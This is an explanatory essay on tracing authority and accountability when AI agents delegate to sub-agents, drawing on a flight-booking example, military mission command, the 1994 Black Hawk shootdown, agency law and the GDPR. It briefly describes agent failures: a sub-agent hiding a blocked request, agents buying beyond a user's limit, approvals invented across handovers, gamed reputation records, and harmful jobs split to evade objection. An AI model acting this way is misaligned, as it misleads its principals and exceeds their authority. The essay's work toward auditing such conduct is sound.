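# Tracing Authorization When AI Agents Dispatch Sub-Agents

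## What has to be traced when one agent tasks another

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary language and pursues it by using other software to do things like search, fill in forms, send messages and pay bills. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that gets its task from another agent rather than directly from a person. These terms describe roles in a job, so the same agent can be a sub-agent to one agent and the orchestrator of several others.

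The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf all the agents act. Authority is what an actor has permission to do for someone else, and the agents' authority comes from the principal. Delegation means passing authority to another actor, and the delegation chain is the ordered sequence of actors through which it passes, starting with the principal. If the last agent in the chain does something the principal never wanted, someone has to establish who authorized what. An outsider needs an audit trail to do this, meaning linked records of what the principal intended, who delegated to whom, what each actor had permission to do, and what happened.

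### A cheap flight

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give a short example in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an informational draft they submitted as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (the body that develops internet standards). A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The original example has no prices, so for illustration, suppose that the user set a limit of 300 euros and the ticket cost 2,400.

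The user wants the money back, but any of the three agents could be at fault. The user's own agent may have asked the agency for "a flight" and left out the limit. It may have passed the limit on, only for the agency's agent to treat 300 euros as a preference. Or the airline's agent may have received a correct request, found no economy seats left and sold a seat in the next class up. The charge on the card is the same in each case, and as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out, the user cannot tell which agent is to blame without records that link intent, delegation and execution.

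Sorting this out means answering four questions:

1. Who asked for what?
2. What authority passed at each step?
3. Did the action fall within that authority?
4. Who can prove any of this?

The first two, the request and the power sent with it, are easy to confuse. Suppose the user's agent asked the agency for a fare of at most 300 euros and sent a card number with a spending limit of 5,000 euros to pay for it. A purchase at 2,400 euros would exceed the requested maximum but stay within the card's limit.

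### Instructions, credentials and permission

The user's sentence about a cheap flight is an instruction, meaning text that tells an agent what to do. The card number is a credential, meaning data that a service checks before allowing an action. Agents act on instructions, while payment and booking systems check credentials, and nothing forces the two to match. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, illustrates this gap with a user who types "summarize and send the report". The user has expressed a goal, from which the model infers a series of operations. A machine cannot check those operations against a goal. It needs an explicit statement of which operations the agent may perform, on which objects, for which recipients, in what period, and how far down the chain of agents the agent may pass the permission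 on. The scope of a grant of authority is the set of actions, resources and limits it covers. The scopes in common use are coarse. For example, "files.read" lets an application read files but does not specify why, or which files the task needs.

Authentication, which establishes who someone is, is often confused with authorization, which determines what they may do. The airline's system may identify the agency's agent with certainty and still have no basis for concluding that the agent may spend 2,400 euros of this user's money. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack sufficient authority for a particular request.

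*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity scheme for agents, has a formal definition of authorization that shows how much hangs on the wording of a permission. A user *u* has authorized agent *X* to exercise permission *p* at time *t* if and only if

- *u* is the registered owner of *X*,
- *u* has granted *X* the permission *p* for a period that includes *t*, and
- *u* has not revoked that grant, revocation being the withdrawal of authority before it would have expired.

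Ownership identifies the human behind the agent, and the grant gives the agent a temporary right to act. In the flight example, the business-class purchase passes the test if *p* is "buy airline tickets" but fails if *p* is "buy one economy ticket for at most 300 euros". The protection therefore depends entirely on whether someone turned the user's sentence into a sufficiently narrow *p*. The condition also covers only one owner and one agent. The booking goes through two more agents, which belong to other companies, so each handover needs a comparable check.

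Attenuation means narrowing the scope of authority at a handover so that the receiver never holds more than the giver. This limits the possible damage. If the user's agent had passed on a payment credential with a 300-euro limit, the worst outcome would have been a bad 300-euro ticket, however badly the agents garbled the request. The limit would not have stopped them from buying a 290-euro ticket to the wrong city.

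### Acting for the user and acting as the user

An agent can present itself to the airline in two ways. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it represents the user. Under impersonation, it acts under the user's identity, for instance by logging in with the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard that fixed these terms for web services, describes the impersonator as "indistinguishable" to the service from the person impersonated. The airline's records would then show that the user bought a business-class ticket, with no mention of an agent.

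Much of today's practice is of the second kind. Agents often operate a web browser as if they were the person at the keyboard, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes as opaque to the outside services that receive the clicks. *AI Identity* (2026) finds the same problem with proper credentials. If an agent replays the credential that a service issued to its user, nobody can later tell the agent's acts from the user's.

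A system can restrict impersonation by scope, by time or to a single use, as Jones and colleagues state explicitly. If an agent impersonated the user with a credential capped at 300 euros, the 2,400-euro purchase would fail, but the record would not show that an agent had tried it. If the credential instead named both the user and the agent but had no cap, the purchase would go through and the record would show who made it. Limiting authority and recording its use are therefore separate jobs, and a system can do either without the other.

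*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three things that a third party, such as the airline at the time of booking, should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the specific actions. If the agent impersonates the user, the airline cannot verify the first and cannot clearly establish the second. Delegation can satisfy all three, but it can do so even with a permission as broad as "buy airline tickets", so these checks alone do not protect the user's 2,100 euros.

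### Being able, being allowed and having to answer

Authority also differs from technical ability. The agency's agent can presumably book any seat on any flight. A poorly worded or malicious request can lead it to use that power for a customer whose permission covers far less. Security specialists call this failure the confused deputy problem.

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced a ban on AI agents that book flights for travellers. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026), the airline cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, and warned that such tools could make "unintended purchases". An agent with a traveller's login and card may well be able to complete a United booking, and the traveller may have told it to, but it lacks United's permission. A single act can therefore need permission from more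 than one party, and a record of the user's consent covers only one of them.

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, and the party that holds it may not be the one with the authority to act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, which it lists separately. If the booking agency hands the purchase to the airline's agent, and the airline does exactly what the agency requested, the agency may still owe the user an answer because the user dealt with the agency. Whether it does depends on contract and law, and no credential can settle it. A technical record can help an investigator find the right party to question. The US standards agency NIST has proposed a project that would trace an action back to the agent that performed it and then to the human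 who delegated the permission, as Biometric Update reports in *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

### Tokens, signatures, hashes and logs

The fourth question, who can prove any of this, depends on a few pieces of ordinary computer security.

A **token** is a digital credential that a service checks before it allows an action. It is a short block of data with entries such as who it is for, what it permits and when it expires. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, like a cloakroom ticket. Jones and colleagues call these bearer tokens.

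A **digital signature** links a message to the holder of a private key. The signer has two mathematically related keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer uses the private key to produce the signature, and anyone can verify it with the public key. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, a signature provides evidence of who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not keep the message confidential. It also does not show whether the message is true. If the user's agent signs a message asking for a fare up to 3,000 euros, the signature proves that the request came from that agent but does not show what the user had typed.

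A **hash** is a fixed-length value computed from a piece of data. Changing "300" to "3,000" in a long request changes its hash. By NIST's definition, it must be computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash, or to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance. The user's agent could therefore give the agency a hash of the original request without revealing the request. In a later dispute, the user can produce the text, and anyone can recompute its hash and check whether it matches the one the agency received.

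A **log** is a list of records that a system adds to as events occur. In an append-only log, operators can add entries but cannot change or remove existing ones. Most systems already keep logs, but Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that these typically record only execution, with entries such as "payment executed". The airline's log would include the 2,400 euros, but the 300 would be recorded elsewhere, if at all.

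These pieces are useful only if the right party holds them. The booking agency could produce a complete log showing that its agent did nothing wrong, but the user would have good reason to doubt it because the agency wrote it. Such a log lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which NIST defines as assurance of integrity and origin that a third party can verify. Kühlewind and Birkholz judge that an agent's record of itself can be useful for monitoring but cannot provide non-repudiation on its own. The user is better off with a request signed by the user's agent, a matching copy at the agency and an independent record from the airline's booking system. If one of them differs, the user can tell roughly where to look.

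### Why sub-agents sharpen an old problem

Three traditions of delegating tasks offer answers to what has to be traced: military command, distributed computing (in which programs on many machines cooperate on one job) and the much newer frameworks that developers use to build language-model agents. The agent frameworks have the difficulties of the other two traditions and some of their own.

The chain of delegation forms while the job is running. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that in older delegated workflows, changes of authorization are explicit and defined beforehand. Agents instead choose their helpers as they go, and permissions may widen, narrow or lapse along the way. The user in the flight example never approved a list of participants, because no list existed when the user pressed enter. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation among agents can also branch and merge, so one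 booking may rest on requests from several branches.

Each agent describes the task to the next in natural language, and part of the principal's intent can be lost each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates how this loss could accumulate. If each handover loses a share ε of the intent, the share lost after *k* handovers is 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. With ε at 3 per cent, a chain of five agents loses about 14 per cent and a chain of ten about 26 per cent. These figures are not measurements, and the assumption of a constant rate looks doubtful because loss in experiments varied with the kind of content. In the office workflows that *EAIR* (2026) tested, 137 of 146 summaries (93.8 per cent) dropped the manager's expression of uncertainty at the first handover, while drift in scope stayed at or below 3.3 per cent. In one recorded run, an approval that nobody had given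 emerged over five handovers.

Restrictions can also weaken without disappearing. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests rewordings that might do this, including a summary that turns an instruction to stop into a caveat and a mention of a similar earlier case that makes a past approval look current. In the flight example, the second would be a note to the agency that this customer "has flown business before".

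Information also gets lost on its way back to the agent that delegated the task. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator told a second agent to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules on automated visitors blocked the page, but the second agent did not report the failure, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason. Similarly, if an airline's agent found no economy seats and did not report it, the user's agent would not know that none were available.

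Some of this is avoidable. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found losses at handover in all six models it tested and traced most of the loss to summaries of summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that part of the loss. The agents in that study were passing on things they had worked out for themselves, which is harder than repeating a price limit, but the remedy suggests sending the airline's agent the user's own words along with the agency's paraphrase.

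Finally, a sub-agent may exist only for the few seconds its sub-task takes, but its effects, such as a non-cancellable ticket, last longer. When the user complains, the process that chose business class may have ended long ago, and the text it was working from may be gone too. Running the chain again is a poor substitute for a record of the first run, because language models do not reliably make the same choice twice, and the second run might well choose a 280-euro economy seat.

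## Mission command: delegating the method and keeping the responsibility

Armies hand tasks down long chains of subordinates, often under fire and with poor communications. In mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them choose the method. Under the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), commanders can pass on authority, but they stay responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

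### From Jena to the commander's intent

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst looked for a better way to command large armies over wide battlefields. They saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, held that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He believed commanders should issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to others. The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888. A subordinate received a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time frame, and had to adapt to the situation, even if that meant departing from earlier directives.

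The US Army adopted parts of the idea early. Its 1905 field regulations included a rule that an order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's independent authority, and nothing more. Its current doctrine has seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Commanders write it themselves, and the Army advises that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. The statement lets subordinates act without further orders when the plan breaks down, and it sets the limits of their initiative. A mission order then gives each unit its task and emphasizes the reason for it, but does not specify the method. The right amount of detail varies even within one operation.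 In an air assault, for example, the flight and the landing need precise timing, while the plan for fighting on the ground can be much looser.

The U.S. Army illustrates this with two letters from the Civil War. On 4 April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, push as far as possible into enemy country and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way" but asked to see a plan of operations as early as possible. Sherman replied on 10 April with a plan and a promise not to let side issues distract him. He also said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or the Union general Nathaniel Banks. Grant could tell from the reply whether Sherman had understood him, and both men now had the goal in writing. In the flight example, the booking agency's agent would likewise restate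 the request, including the 300-euro limit, before buying anything.

Intent also has to be passed down through more than one level of command. Each commander's intent fits within the intent of the commander two levels up, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Suppose a brigade wants to keep enemy reserves away from a river crossing. It tells a battalion to hold a road junction, and the battalion tells a company to block the northern road. If the reserves take a track to the south, the company will keep guarding an empty road unless it also knows the brigade's purpose, in which case it can see that its task has become pointless and move.

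The Army requires subordinates to use their initiative when orders no longer fit the situation. They must first consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. They should contact their commander if time permits. If they are unsure whether to call or to act on a fleeting opportunity, they should act, provided they can stay within the commander's intent.

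The Army prefers to support the case for mission command with historical success stories. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions and communications they found, and some Germans reported ten times as many paratroopers as there were. The Army chose such cases for teaching, so they show what initiative can achieve but not how often it goes wrong.

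### What a commander can pass on

Commanders delegate authority in specified areas, based on their judgment of each subordinate's ability and experience, and identify the decisions they must make themselves. They are supposed to supply the information, forces, materiel and time the task requires. The U.S. Army states, "While commanders can delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility." Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use delegated authority, and the commander remains "solely responsible and accountable" for their actions. The Army's command policy, Army Regulation 600-20, also makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do.

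In the same chapter, the Army also gives subordinates "both responsibility and authority" to fulfil the commander's intent. The two statements are compatible if "responsibility" has two meanings: the obligation to carry out a task, which a subordinate acquires, and the duty to answer to higher command for the outcome, which the commander never loses. Each act of delegation adds someone who must answer for the outcome without releasing anyone above them. If a company shells the wrong village, the company commander answers to the battalion commander, who answers to the brigade commander for the same shelling.

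Authority, by contrast, can shrink on its way down. US joint doctrine, which covers operations by several armed services together, has three grades of it:

- **Combatant command** is the broad authority that federal law gives to the head of a major command, such as the one for Europe. It includes organising forces, assigning tasks and directing training and logistics. The holder cannot delegate it.
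- **Operational control** is the authority to command subordinate forces, assign them tasks, designate objectives and give the direction needed for a mission. A commander can delegate it.
- **Tactical control** is the detailed and usually local direction of movements and manoeuvres. A commander can delegate this too.

An officer with tactical control of a helicopter unit can tell it where to fly but cannot give it a new objective. Military command relationships like this one attenuate authority in a few fixed steps, whereas some digital credentials can limit it to particular actions, files or amounts of money.

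Armies record some of this delegation in writing. Army orders have five standard paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. A fragmentary order changes part of an existing order without repeating the rest. Headquarters staff also keep a journal of messages, orders and events, with the time of each. An investigator can compare a brigade's order with the battalion order that followed it and check the journal for when each arrived.

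An action is harder to trace when the order for it was spoken or signalled, because such an order leaves a record only if somebody writes it down. It is also harder to trace when a subordinate departs from the plan on their own initiative, because no specific order covers what they did. Their authority comes from the intent paragraph, and they owe their commander a report explaining the action once they can make one. Someone still has to judge whether the action served the intent.

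### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort that protected Kurds in the region and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The episode is a good test of whether people in a chain know who holds which authority, though a poor test of mission orders, because the air operation ran on detailed procedures.

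GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the investigative agency of the US Congress, describes how authority was divided. The US commander in Europe had delegated operational control of the assigned American units to the commander of a combined task force. Below that level, several people had some authority over the same airspace, including the crew of an AWACS (a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other planes) and a separate Airborne Command Element, which flew on the same aircraft and represented the air commander.

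| Who | Authority | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| Task force commander | Operational control | Assigned US Army and Air Force units |
| Task force commander | Tactical control | Turkish, French and British forces |
| Air component | Operational control | AWACS aircraft and fighters |
| Air component | Tactical control | Army helicopters |
| AWACS crew | Control of flights, warning and identification | Coalition aircraft and unknown contacts |
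| Airborne Command Element | Power to stop an engagement | Fighters in the no-fly zone |

The Black Hawk helicopters took off from Zakhu, inside the no-fly zone, and headed for Irbil. The AWACS crew knew this, but the fighter pilots, who were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered it, did not know the helicopters were already there.

The F-15 pilots picked up two radar contacts and, by their account, tried and failed to identify them electronically. They twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS. Its crew had access to electronic information showing friendly aircraft nearby but did not warn the pilots. The helicopter crews heard none of this because their radios were on a different frequency.

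Each pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters, too fast and too far away to have much chance of seeing their markings. The lead pilot took them for Soviet-designed Iraqi Hinds. When he asked the wingman for confirmation, the wingman did not say he had been unable to identify them. The lead pilot fired one missile at the rear helicopter and directed the wingman to shoot down the other.

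The Airborne Command Element could have stopped this. The Airspace Control Order, which set the rules for all aircrews, required the pilots to report unidentified aircraft to the element and gave the element the power to call off an attack. The pilots did not make that report. Afterwards, the commander of the air component told the accident board that the element had no decision-making authority over such encounters. Others who knew the arrangements better, including the air component's director of operations, contradicted him, but the board cited his inaccurate statement in its report. The commander had misdescribed authority that his own organisation had delegated, even though the order set it out in writing.

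Another part of the chain was stated only orally. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored the Airborne Command Element when it told them to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft. The director of operations then issued an oral reminder that fighter pilots must report to the element. The accident board never learned of this reminder. Its account also omitted the pilots' duty to report, because the board had concluded that the element knew about the intercept that led to the shootdown anyway. A board representative told GAO that making such contact "may not have been common practice".

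The board had gathered 25 volumes of documentation with about 700 pieces of supporting evidence, and GAO interviewed more than 160 people, but nobody could establish why the fighters received no electronic reply from the helicopters. The board's president blamed a wrong code in the Black Hawks' equipment. A later Air Force analysis found that some of the queries the pilots described should have received a reply regardless of the code.

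### Who answered for the shootdown

The military investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried one of them, the AWACS senior director, for dereliction of duty and acquitted him. One officer received a letter of reprimand as nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters and three faced no adverse action. Both pilots received reprimands. The American commander of the task force received a milder letter of admonition and moved to a post without command. The Air Force chief of staff later judged some of the officers' performance evaluations too lenient and took further action, including barring the two pilots from flying duties for three years.

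A commander's responsibility for everything the command does is therefore a professional rule, and a commander who breaks it can lose the post. A criminal conviction requires proof of what a particular person did wrong, which can be hard to find when a dozen people in a chain each contributed a small failure. GAO could not fully check how the military had decided these cases. The Department of Defense refused to let it interview the officers who had run the disciplinary process, saying this would endanger the independence of military justice. GAO could reconstruct the decision to open fire in more detail than the decisions about punishment.

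Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), explained it by practical drift, a slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. His explanation does not depend on unusually bad pilots or controllers. Planners write rules assuming that units will have to work closely together. Most days they do not, so each unit adapts the rules to its own work, and nothing bad happens. When the units do have to work together, each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. Snook also found that responsibility for the helicopters was spread so widely on the AWACS that nobody took it. In the fighters, the wingman was the lead pilot's squadron commander, so the lead pilot could expect his commander to correct him, while the commander deferred to him as flight leader.

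This kind of explanation is easy to apply after an accident, because almost any organisation departs from its rules somewhere. In this case, it has separate support from the ignored instruction a week earlier and the board representative's doubt that pilots usually made the required report. But it does not explain everything. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat and that the pilots had no reason to hurry, and the Airspace Control Order existed partly to slow such encounters down.

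### Human judgment and autonomous weapons

The armed forces have had to decide how much of such a decision they may leave to a machine. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term, so the required level varies with the weapon and the situation, and a human need not control the weapon manually. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms, and an agent that hands out office work is not a weapon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews thereafter, so the 2023 wording may be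 out of date. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI, and it defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", which means that software can carry out a decision but cannot be part of the chain.

### A civilian framework for AI agents

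*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, draws on management theory, aviation and medicine, but not on military command. Several of its ideas from human organisations nevertheless fit the Black Hawk case. An authority gradient is a gap in rank or experience steep enough to stop people from speaking up. A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can effectively supervise, and the paper applies the idea to how many agents a person can oversee before fatigue leads to errors.

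Under the proposal, permissions would depend on the stakes. An agent could hold standing permission for routine work that is easy to undo. For critical work, it would receive access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, in some cases only after a human approved. Permissions would narrow at each handover, and "meta-permissions" would govern which ones an agent could grant, much as a commander reserves certain decisions. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell or its behaviour looked suspicious, the system would cancel active credentials along the whole chain.

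Accountability would follow the contracts. In the flight example, the user's agent would hold the booking agency's agent liable for the business-class ticket, and the agency's agent would seek recourse from the airline's. Neither the agency's agent nor the airline's could avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. This arrangement is close to the Army's rule, although the researchers' definition of delegation includes a *transfer* of responsibility and accountability, which the Army rules out.

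Each agent would also check the work of the one below it and send a signed report upwards. The air commander's 1994 testimony shows the weakness of relying on such reports, since a superior can be honestly mistaken about a subordinate's powers. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring the agency's agent to forward the airline agent's signed statement along with its own, and by having the system keep an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom.

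Long chains would also contain what the researchers call liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Both options depart from mission command. In the Army, a colonel cannot relieve a general of responsibility by offering to take all of it, and a subordinate who is unsure and short of time should usually act instead of stopping to ask.

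The difference comes largely from how much harm waiting can do. A unit that stops to ask may lose the battle, while asking a user about a 2,400-euro ticket takes a few minutes of their time. The researchers make a similar distinction when they call for stricter controls on irreversible actions. "When in doubt, act" would be a bad default for an agent that buys non-cancellable tickets, but a reasonable one for an agent shutting down a server during an attack. The researchers propose a framework but report no experiments showing whether agents would stop at the right moments.

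### What soldiers bring to the task

A mission order can be short because its readers already know much of the background. The U.S. Army tells commanders never to repeat standard procedures or anything else the force commonly understands, which officers learn from shared schooling, doctrine and exercises. A sub-agent may have only its general training and the text the orchestrator sends. If that text is as brief as a mission order but leaves out the background, the request is vague and the sub-agent will fill the gaps with guesses.

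Agents built on the same language model share their training more literally than any two officers do. They may also share the mistakes that came from it, so a second copy is a weak check on the first. The booking agency's agent and the airline's agent may run on different models with different instructions, and then the user cannot know what they have in common.

Trust is harder to reproduce. In the Army's account, it grows over time from shared experience, with few shortcuts, and commanders give more authority to those who have shown good judgment. A sub-agent that exists for a few seconds has no time to earn trust. The DeepMind researchers suggest a public record of past performance instead, but they note that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy tasks. A record for one version of a model may also be a poor guide to the next. The Army faces a similar problem in large-scale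 combat, where units regroup so often that commanders have to assume a basic level of competence in teams they have never worked with. They can do so because those teams went through the same training system and answer to the same military law.

Soldiers can also be punished under that law. The punishments after the shootdown were mostly mild, but they ended one officer's command and kept two pilots from flying for three years. Nobody can do anything comparable to a program. An operator can revoke its credentials or stop using it, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a financial stake that the agent would forfeit for failing to deliver. The money would ultimately come from a person or a company, so even if the agent doesn't care about losing it, the penalty would give whoever builds or runs the agent a reason to test it better. The paper also warns against the "moral crumple zone", in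 which a human with no real control is in the chain only to absorb the blame.

Soldiers have to refuse some orders. US service members must obey lawful orders, but "I was told to" is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful. Each person in the chain of command is therefore supposed to act as a check on the one above. The DeepMind researchers describe current AI systems as complying unless a request triggers a safety rule, and they want agents to question requests that are technically permitted but make little sense in context. A malicious principal can get around even careful agents by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking parts, so that no sub-agent sees enough of it to object.

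Passing the purpose down two levels, as the Army does, would give a sub-agent more to judge by, but it would also reveal more of the principal's private information. If the airline's agent learns that the user wants a cheap economy seat for at most 300 euros, it has grounds to question a business-class booking, but it also has little reason to offer the seat for 180 euros.

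## Subagents and subprocessors in law

A lawyer or broker who acts for a client usually needs the client's permission before handing the work to somebody else. Agency law, which courts in common-law countries developed over centuries, sets out how to get that permission and who is responsible for the result. So does Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Both assume that everyone in the chain is a person or an organisation.

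### When a delegate may delegate

The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the standard summary of US agency law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote it. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The agent has actual authority for an act if, at that moment, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. A travel agent told to "get me to Rome on Friday" can reasonably believe the client wants an ordinary ticket, but probably not a chartered jet.

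Under the old maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate cannot delegate. For example, a client who chose a lawyer for her skill should not end up with a stranger. Kolt's law review article *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes two exceptions in the Restatement. An agent may appoint a subagent if the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. An agent may also appoint one in an emergency or other unforeseen situation, if the agent cannot feasibly contact the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

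Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of what the agent agreed to do for the principal, and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment. Apparent authority exists when the principal's behaviour gives outsiders good reason to think the agent has permission. The principal's consent to the appointment can be implied. For example, a client who asks a London solicitor to handle a lawsuit in Madrid can expect the solicitor to engage a Spanish lawyer. If the Spanish lawyer is a subagent and misses a filing deadline, the solicitor is responsible to the client.

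Someone hired by an agent may be a subagent or a co-agent. Suppose a landlord has a property manager. With the landlord's consent, the manager hires a letting agency to find tenants and collect their deposits, which is part of the manager's own job. The agency is a subagent, and if it loses the deposits, the manager is responsible to the landlord. The manager also hires a caretaker on behalf of the landlord, who pays and instructs the caretaker directly. The caretaker is a co-agent, because both the caretaker and the manager work directly for the landlord. If the caretaker steals from a tenant, the manager is not responsible for the theft just because the manager did the hiring, although the landlord could complain if the manager never checked the caretaker's references.

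The Restatement acknowledges that these roles can shift during a transaction. A travel agency may act for the traveller while it looks for a fare and for the airline when it issues the ticket. Anyone tracing authority through the agency would have to establish which role it had when the problem occurred.

### A written chain of data processors

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. If an employer hires a payroll firm, and the firm wants to store the payslips with a hosting company, the employer is the controller, the payroll firm is its processor and the hosting company would be a sub-processor. *Article 28 Processor* (2016) requires the payroll firm to get the employer's written authorisation before it uses the hosting company. The authorisation can be specific, naming the hosting company, or general.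 If it is general, the payroll firm must tell the employer about any planned addition or replacement of sub-processors so that the employer can object.

The payroll firm must then bind the hosting company by contract to the same data protection obligations that it owes the employer. *What does it mean if you are a processor?*, guidance from the British regulator, the ICO, describes these as terms that offer an equivalent level of protection. If the hosting company fails to meet them, the payroll firm remains fully liable to the employer, according to GDPRLocal's compliance guide *What is a Sub-Processor Under GDPR?* The ICO adds that a processor that steps outside the controller's instructions becomes a controller for that processing and takes on a controller's duties.

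In 2024 the Danish data protection authority asked how far down the chain a controller has to look. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, answered in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) that the controller has to look at the whole chain. It should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor available at all times, even for low-risk data, and processors should supply these details and keep them current. When an employer uses a payroll firm, for example, the firm can propose a hosting company, but the employer makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The employer does not have to collect every contract in the chain and can judge case by case which ones it needs to see. It should check more thoroughly when a failure could seriously harm people.

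An auditor can therefore ask the employer for the written authorisation, the current list of companies, the documented instructions and, if necessary, the contracts. Together these show who had permission to handle the payslips and on what terms, but only an access log could show who opened a particular payslip.

AI agents fit awkwardly into this scheme. Suppose a company's orchestrator finds a translation agent run by another firm and sends it a letter containing a client's customer data. The company may have engaged a new sub-processor in a few seconds, although even a general authorisation requires it to tell the client beforehand. The company could restrict the orchestrator to firms the client has already approved, but this would remove some of the flexibility that made the orchestrator attractive.

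Conversely, if a company runs fifty sub-agents on its own servers and no other organisation receives the data, Article 28 does not require a new authorisation for any of the fifty handovers, and the legal record would show only one processor.

### Why a program is not a subagent

Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, a principal or agent must be an individual, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. A comment on that section treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, its user faces the same legal consequences as with any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user foresaw the malfunction.

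In the flight example, a court would therefore look at the user, the company that supplied the user's agent, the booking agency and the airline, rather than at the three programs. Whether any of these companies is a subagent depends on what the companies agreed with each other and with the user. If the user runs the first agent on a home computer, there may be no legal agent at that step, because the user is only using a complicated tool.

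The United States also has a model law that covers contracts made by programs, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates actions or responds to electronic records without an individual's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. If the Act governed the flight purchase, the user could not escape the contract merely because no human had reviewed it.

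Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent undo the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. The rule suits a customer who types 100 instead of 10, but it fits poorly when the customer's own program made the mistake. The drafters foresaw programs that could learn and change their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent". They wrote no rule on when one electronic agent may engage another.

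### Air Canada's chatbot

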